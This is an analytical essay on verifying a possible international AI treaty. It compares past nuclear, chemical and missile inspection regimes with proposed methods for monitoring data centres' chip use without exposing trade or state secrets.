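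The host can still ask for managed access to stop the spread of weapons know-how, meet safety and security rules, or protect commercially sensitive information. The arrangements must let the IAEA establish that there is no undeclared activity. At an enrichment plant, for example, inspectors can measure the uranium and wipe surfaces for telltale particles without studying how the centrifuges work. Baker finds no known major failure of the inspections in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol.

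The American version of the Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009, lets the United States exclude any activity, place or information of direct national security significance. The exclusion does little harm because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspections there were never meant to show that it had none. A limit on training runs would bind the United States too, so the same exclusion would be a serious loophole.

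### Missile bases

American and Soviet leaders argued about inspections for decades before they agreed to any on each other's missiles. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt and spying each side would tolerate. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

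The first limits on long-range missiles, in the 1970s, relied on satellites for verification. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles introduced inspections, and Washington and Moscow extended them to long-range missiles in START I, which took effect in 1994. Both treaties allowed inspectors to monitor a missile factory permanently. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned or limited item.

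New START, which replaced these arrangements in 2011, ended the permanent watch and gave each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the host opened its front section, keeping each warhead covered so they could count the warheads without seeing their exact shape. Inspectors could use a radiation detector to check objects that the host said were not nuclear.

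Each side could accept inspections partly because they revealed little that the other did not already know. Satellites had found the silos long before. Both countries also kept missile submarines at sea, so neither could use what it learned at a base to destroy the other's whole arsenal. The visits were reciprocal, and inspectors had only a narrow question about numbers to answer. Although state secrecy was at stake, the two governments exchanged lists of their weapons and the bases that held them.

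Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. President Putin complained that Ukraine had attacked Russia's bomber bases with Western help, and said it was absurd for NATO countries to ask to inspect those bases. This is a severe case of the transparency-security trade-off, because what an inspector might learn about a base is more useful to an enemy that is helping to attack it. Putin may also have wanted to retaliate. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, which suggests that Russia objected more to the visits or to American policy than to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

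### Warrants and personal privacy

Personal privacy played only a small part in these negotiations. Baker lists privacy rights as one of 11 pressures on negotiators of nuclear inspections, alongside state and commercial secrets, cost and national sovereignty. Nothing suggests that privacy decided the outcome in any of the four cases.

During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may examine delivery vehicles as they leave a site, but they may not search staff or their private cars. The draft superintelligence treaty would allow searches of people. A practical reason for the difference is that a worker could carry a model's weights out on a pocket-sized drive, while a stockpile of nerve gas would be too large to hide that way. Treaty inspections of data centres could therefore intrude on employees more than chemical inspections do.

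In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refuses, although they need less evidence than the police do. Congress applied the same principle to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, the government then needs an administrative warrant, which a judge must issue promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant falls under the convention and that the OPCW chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

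A foreign accusation might not establish probable cause. Bailey pointed out that the accusing state did not have to supply enough evidence to do so, and Senator Joe Biden, who supported the convention, agreed. The convention allows for this by letting a host state take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property, as long as it does not use them to conceal a violation. Bailey also doubted that a warrant would protect companies in practice, because a firm that insisted on one would look guilty.

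Like the United States, Australia has an implementing law that deals with warrants and managed access (Australian Government, 2014). The premises usually belong to a company, so these rules protect commercial property with a right that people associate with the home. They would matter for AI because most large American data centres are privately owned. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to provide access to a challenged site. The draft superintelligence treaty would allow 24 hours, which would leave little time to get a warrant from a judge if the owner refused access.

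### Talks between the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to an AI treaty, have begun to talk about AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, officials held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the countries' first AI dialogue. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" in consultations that also covered trade (2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

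Xi then visited Washington. He called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) calls these steps short of a major breakthrough. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence, though Trump did not define superintelligence.

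Nothing public shows that either side has raised inspection or verification of AI computing in these talks, although they may have done so in private. The measures they have announced do not need it. An incident channel works if each government chooses to report its own accidents, and a promise to keep AI under human control concerns how people use a system, which an inspector could not check by counting chips.

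For now, the United States monitors Chinese access to advanced chips through its own export rules, which do not need China's consent. Neither government has publicly asked to inspect the other's data centres, so neither has had to explain why it would refuse. The talks therefore provide no evidence yet about whether secrecy would be the main obstacle to inspections.

### From missile silos to data centres

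Baker is fairly optimistic that the approach to inspections that worked for nuclear weapons could work for AI chips. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be tolerable. With enough preparation, including secure ways to inspect chips without exposing data, Baker expects the remaining secrecy problems to be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

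The historical record does not firmly support that conclusion. Studies of inspections draw on the agreements that governments reached, which may be the ones where secrecy was easiest to protect. Four cases are also too few to isolate a cause. The chemical and biological negotiations had very similar confidentiality rules, but chemical inspections were expected to be more effective, and chemical companies stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out. Either difference might explain why the chemical negotiations succeeded and the biological ones failed.

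Data centres also differ from the sites that inspectors know. A missile silo has one purpose, whereas a data centre may mix commercial and secret government work. The usual ways of protecting secrets during an inspection may not work in a data centre either. At a chemical plant, the host can log off the computers and cover the screens because the inspectors are there to check the chemicals, but at a data centre they would be there to inspect the computers themselves.

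How well the comparison with arms control works depends on what an AI treaty would measure. Inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles. Finding out what the chips computed last month is more like inspecting for biological weapons. An operator can erase a chip's memory in seconds, and the records that remain may also describe legitimate secret work.

Governments may also have less reason to accept intrusive inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers agreed to limits partly because each knew that it could not win an arms race outright. Daley points out that a country that expects a lasting monopoly from advanced AI has no such reason for restraint. Baker thought in 2023 that states would tolerate a smaller burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a relatively low priority. That priority may be rising now that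 presidents discuss superintelligence at summits.

Baker and Daley both see a case for starting work on monitoring before a treaty exists. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Daley suggests joint technical trials, modelled on the work of an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. The 1996 test ban treaty then adopted their ideas. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long effort, and proposes short cycles of testing that measure both what a monitoring system can detect and what confidential information it leaks.

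## Whether monitoring can work without revealing secrets

A host cannot protect its secrets by covering the screens when inspectors are examining the computers themselves. Engineers have proposed machines that would examine the secret material and report to the inspector only whether the host is complying. If these machines worked, the transparency-security trade-off would be much less severe, because a rival would learn very little from closer monitoring.

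### Information barriers

The idea of an information barrier comes from nuclear disarmament. Inspectors can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only a pass or a fail. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, describes two American examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed version of the radiation reading.

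The host has to know that the device sends out only the answer, and the inspector has to know that the host has not rigged the device to show a pass.

A pass-or-fail answer carries one bit of information. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 trillion bits. Even if a dishonest inspector could make every answer carry a stolen bit, they would need about 146 million years to copy the model at 300 answers a day. Smaller secrets are harder to protect. Baker and colleagues warn that outputs measured in kilobytes could leak an algorithm, and leaking a kilobyte at 300 bits a day would take less than a month. Some state secrets fit in a single bit, such as whether a laboratory is working on a new warhead.

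The host therefore needs a say in which questions are asked, as well as a limit on the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides read the test program in advance and that the program be able to run a model without reading out individual weights.

Confidential computing builds a similar barrier into the chip. The developer and the inspector each supply encrypted data, such as a model and a set of test questions, and unlock it only for a program that both have approved. The hardware keeps the inputs secret and signs the result to show which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests this way with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the method as still needing research and development before governments could rely on it for AI chips. Both sides must also trust the company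 that made the chip, and China has little reason to trust Nvidia.

### One design from declaration to verdict

Cankaya's design assumes that the two governments distrust each other's chips completely. It works with existing AI hardware, and confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. Suppose that American inspectors are monitoring a Chinese data centre where a company runs a chatbot. The process would go as follows:

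1. The host declares the data centre and its chips, and the two sides agree which groups of machines to monitor.
2. Guards, cameras and sensors cover the perimeter. They record who goes in and which machines they touch, and raise an alarm if radio or sound signals suggest that data is leaving by an unmonitored route.
3. On each monitored cable, a piece of fused glass fibre splits the light and sends a copy of the traffic to a simple recording device.
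4. The device turns each slice of traffic into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing one bit of the traffic changes the hash completely, and nobody can work back from the hash to the traffic. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The company keeps the traffic and computes the same hashes itself, to confirm that the device sent nothing else. Engineers call the hashes cryptographic commitments, because the company cannot change its records later without causing a mismatch.
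5. The inspectors pick hashes at random. The company brings the matching traffic, the model and the settings it used into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room holds three small clusters: one that China trusts, one that the United States trusts and one from a third party. Each repeats the work, compares the result with the record and checks it against the rules.
6. If the three clusters agree, the room releases a verdict. By default this is only a list of the hashes that passed. After a failure it could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Both sides see the same message.

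The table shows what each party could learn if everything worked as intended.

| Step | Inspecting state | Firm | Host state | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Location, owner and number of chips | Which of its sites the agreement covers | The firm's full inventory | Perhaps that the site is under inspection |
| Perimeter | Staff movements, layout, power supply | Who the inspectors are and what they bring | The same as the firm | Nothing |
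| Recording and hashing | Roughly how much traffic there is | Nothing new | Nothing, unless it demands the stored traffic | That the firm keeps messages longer, if it says so |
| Random re-running | Nothing beyond the verdict | Which periods the inspectors chose | Nothing beyond the verdict | Nothing |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | Pass or fail | Whether the firm broke the rules | Nothing, unless someone publishes it |

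Cankaya treats the firm and its government as a single party. The design therefore protects both from the foreign inspectors, but it does not protect the firm from its own government. The host state would choose one of the three clusters, and that cluster would process the firm's weights and its users' messages. A Chinese or American developer worried about its own government would have to rely on domestic law.

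How much the software in the room has to examine depends on the rule being enforced. For a ban on training, it only has to establish that the chips were answering questions. Cankaya also wants the system to detect forbidden uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, which requires the software to assess what people wrote. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI models might eventually do this work, but are unsure when they will be reliable enough. Unlike a human auditor's memory, a model's can be wiped afterwards.

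### How many segments an inspector has to check

Random sampling keeps the exposure small. If a share p of all segments breaks the rule and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Rarer violations take more checks:

| Segments checked | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
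|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 300 daily checks would expose one request in 57 million. If someone made ten requests a day for a year, the chance that the sealed room processed any of them would be about 1 in 15,500.

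The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The inspector chooses at random, and the host cannot predict or influence the choice.
- The hashes cover all the work on the declared chips.
- The host has no undeclared chips.
- A check always recognises a violation. If it recognised only half of them, the chance of catching a 1% violation rate with 300 checks would fall to 78%.

Whether 300 checks a day are enough also depends on the limit in the agreement. At 30% of peak speed, 200,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10^24 operations a day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the draft superintelligence treaty would ban new training, is about a fifth of that. If every segment contained the same amount of computation, the inspector could expect to check part of such a run about 58 times, however long it took. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the treaty would require approval, the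 inspector would have only a 44% chance of checking any part of it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 checks a day, though the room would still examine only a tiny fraction of the requests.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, which they call layers. Three depend on technology and three on people. In principle each could verify an agreement by itself, and a treaty could combine several in case one failed.

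| Layer | What it draws on | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Code, models and data, in sealed form | Severe unsolved security problems; may need new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Analysis unsolved; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings, plus re-running of declared work | Analysis unsolved; probably needs separate trusted computers |
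| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | What employees reveal under questioning | Could start with little preparation; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can obtain | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

Researchers have found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but the technical layers of monitoring still need substantial research. The layers that are ready soonest, interviews and spying, protect secrets least. Interviewers can keep to an agreed list of questions but can't be made to forget what they hear, and spies accept no limits on what they collect.

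Baker and colleagues tested their analysis in interviews with 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, chip design and AI policy. The reported remarks are mostly about technology, so they are better evidence of whether the protections would work than of whether governments would trust them. Six interviewees favoured giving security functions a separate part of the chip, a feature Nvidia's AI chips lacked. But one of the six said that whenever security researchers had obtained such a component, they had broken its protection. Another said it was "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. Two academics said that these companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

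One interviewee was more optimistic about software, and thought a small program that keeps a computer's users apart could be safe enough even for high-stakes work if it were extensively audited.

The interviews also suggest that protecting one firm's secrets may expose another's. An interviewee described a security laboratory that did 90% of its testing on hardware with published designs, which is much easier to study. Baker and colleagues accept that securing chips against a hostile state, which would make a developer's weights safer, may require chipmakers to disclose a good deal of intellectual property.

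### Physical access in place of new technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) relied more on inspectors at the sites. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff later drafted the superintelligence treaty. The report argued that inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. It called re-running work on computers that both sides trust "a tall order" and said that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed needed years of research. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the report takes much the same view.

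Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart also proposed linking groups of, say, 128 chips with cables that are fast enough for using AI models to answer questions but too slow for training large ones. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. Inspectors could more easily recognise training from power use or network traffic if the host first let them study samples of its work, but this would expose some of that work.

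This approach protects secrets in software better than secrets about buildings. A chatbot company could accept a check on its cables with little risk of revealing its training methods, but a defence ministry would risk revealing more by letting inspectors into its buildings.

### Prototypes and results of 2026

Cankaya's complete system exists only on paper, but engineers have begun to test some of its parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, of which Cankaya is the lead author, estimates that a demonstration of the recording device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The company Amodo Design is testing network taps. A treaty would probably need the filter that removes hidden signals from the traffic to run on simple, fixed hardware, and nobody has yet built such a version.

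Re-running work is useful only if an honest host gets the same result twice. AI chips round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the answer slightly. Cankaya showed that ordinary software can reproduce a chip's arithmetic exactly for Qwen3 4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. A reader of the draft objected that forcing every program in a data centre to be exactly repeatable would be a huge burden. Cankaya replied that most software for inference, which means using a trained model to answer questions, is already repeatable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

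Cankaya would start by verifying inference, and would audit finished models until engineers can verify training directly. This order affects whose information is exposed. If inspectors confirm that chips are not training by re-running samples of the queries the chips processed, those samples contain users' messages rather than a developer's training methods.

Power meter readings reveal less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current an Nvidia H200 draws during training, inference and other work. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place.

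A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. The host would compute a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output, and the inspector could check the proof without seeing the private data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that neither side would have to trust any hardware, but that the proofs take a lot of computation to produce.

The computation required may be tolerable for small samples. In a test that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, three chips could produce over 300 proofs a day. A model 100 times as large would need about 28 chips to produce as many, if proving time kept rising as slowly with model size as it did in the test. The usual versions of these proofs hide a model's weights but disclose its architecture,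 such as the number of layers, which leading developers also keep secret. Reproducing AI chips' rounding inside a proof is also an unsolved problem.

Experts disagree widely about how long it would take to build verification into AI hardware. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported estimates that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Chips that neither side trusts, and the sealed room

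A government cannot easily prove that a chip has no hidden functions. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could make a malicious change that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Replacing chips that turned out to be insecure would also be difficult, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion by Baker and colleagues' figures.

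Cankaya proposes that each side use its own computers, so that both need to trust only glass fibre and other simple parts that they can examine. The risk is then in the sealed room, where the inspecting state's cluster would process weights, code and private messages. The host's secrets would be safe only if nothing except the verdict left the room, and Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious. The room could be as small as three racks of computers, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But putting a room in every data centre would create many places to guard, while using a few shared rooms would require the host to send its secrets out of the building. Cankaya prefers a room in every data centre but leaves the question open. The UN board also mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

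Baker and colleagues propose a similar facility in which the inspector supplies and runs the computers while the host controls the space around them. The host would block radio signals, supervise the operators and check what they took out of the facility. A guard might take a bribe, but Baker and colleagues reply that a host already accepts that risk in its own data centres. This answer is reasonable for weights that a company uses every day, but weaker for classified material, which a government would not normally put into a rival's computer.

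The protection also depends on how often the system raises a false alarm. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of honest segments, 300 checks a day would produce about 1,100 false alarms a year at each data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear results in stages, first asking for an explanation, then requesting more detailed output and, as a last resort, reading the code. A false alarm could therefore reveal far more than the one bit the system reveals when it works. Several readers of Cankaya's draft doubted that AI software could recognise forbidden uses without many such errors. Checking a limit on the size of training runs would require less judgement, so it should cause fewer errors.

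### What stays exposed

The largest remaining risk to users is probably that a company might have to store messages it would otherwise delete. Some AI companies promise customers that they will keep none. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, storing only random samples, exempting small customers, or letting large ones hold their own data. These measures would also leave less data for the host's own police to demand.

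Employees would give up more privacy, because cameras would record their movements and inspectors might interview them. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues would have relevant staff regularly visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that an employer could not tell who had reported something. They advise against developing better lie detectors for the interviews because governments could abuse the technology.

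Competitors would learn little about a developer's weights, data or methods if the sealed room stayed secure. They might still learn the size of its data centres, and a series of declarations would show how fast the developer was expanding. Cankaya thinks companies are likely to accept a monitoring system only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

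Monitoring would protect state secrets less than personal privacy or trade secrets. A sample of records that shows no violations is useful only if the inspector knows that the records cover every relevant chip, so the host has to reveal how many chips it has and where they are. In reply to a reader, Cankaya agreed that the design needs chip tracking that both sides trust, but left that problem to others. Encryption might protect the chip register on its way to the inspectors, but they would still have to visit the sites, and the larger ones are already visible by satellite.

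Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than weights or algorithms, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN board is more worried, and considers the trade-off between transparency and security most acute where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. The Soviet precedent is only partly reassuring, because a data centre, unlike a missile submarine, cannot move once a rival knows where it is. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting data centres with deterrence and physical shielding. They also think past arms control negotiators worried more about leaks that endangered security than about trade secrets.

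Classified work is the hardest case. A defence ministry might refuse to let a sample of its simulations or intercepted messages enter a room with an American or Chinese computer in it, even if only a short verdict came out. If the ministry withheld that work, the sampling would no longer cover the chips that ran it, and those chips would become exempt from the agreement.
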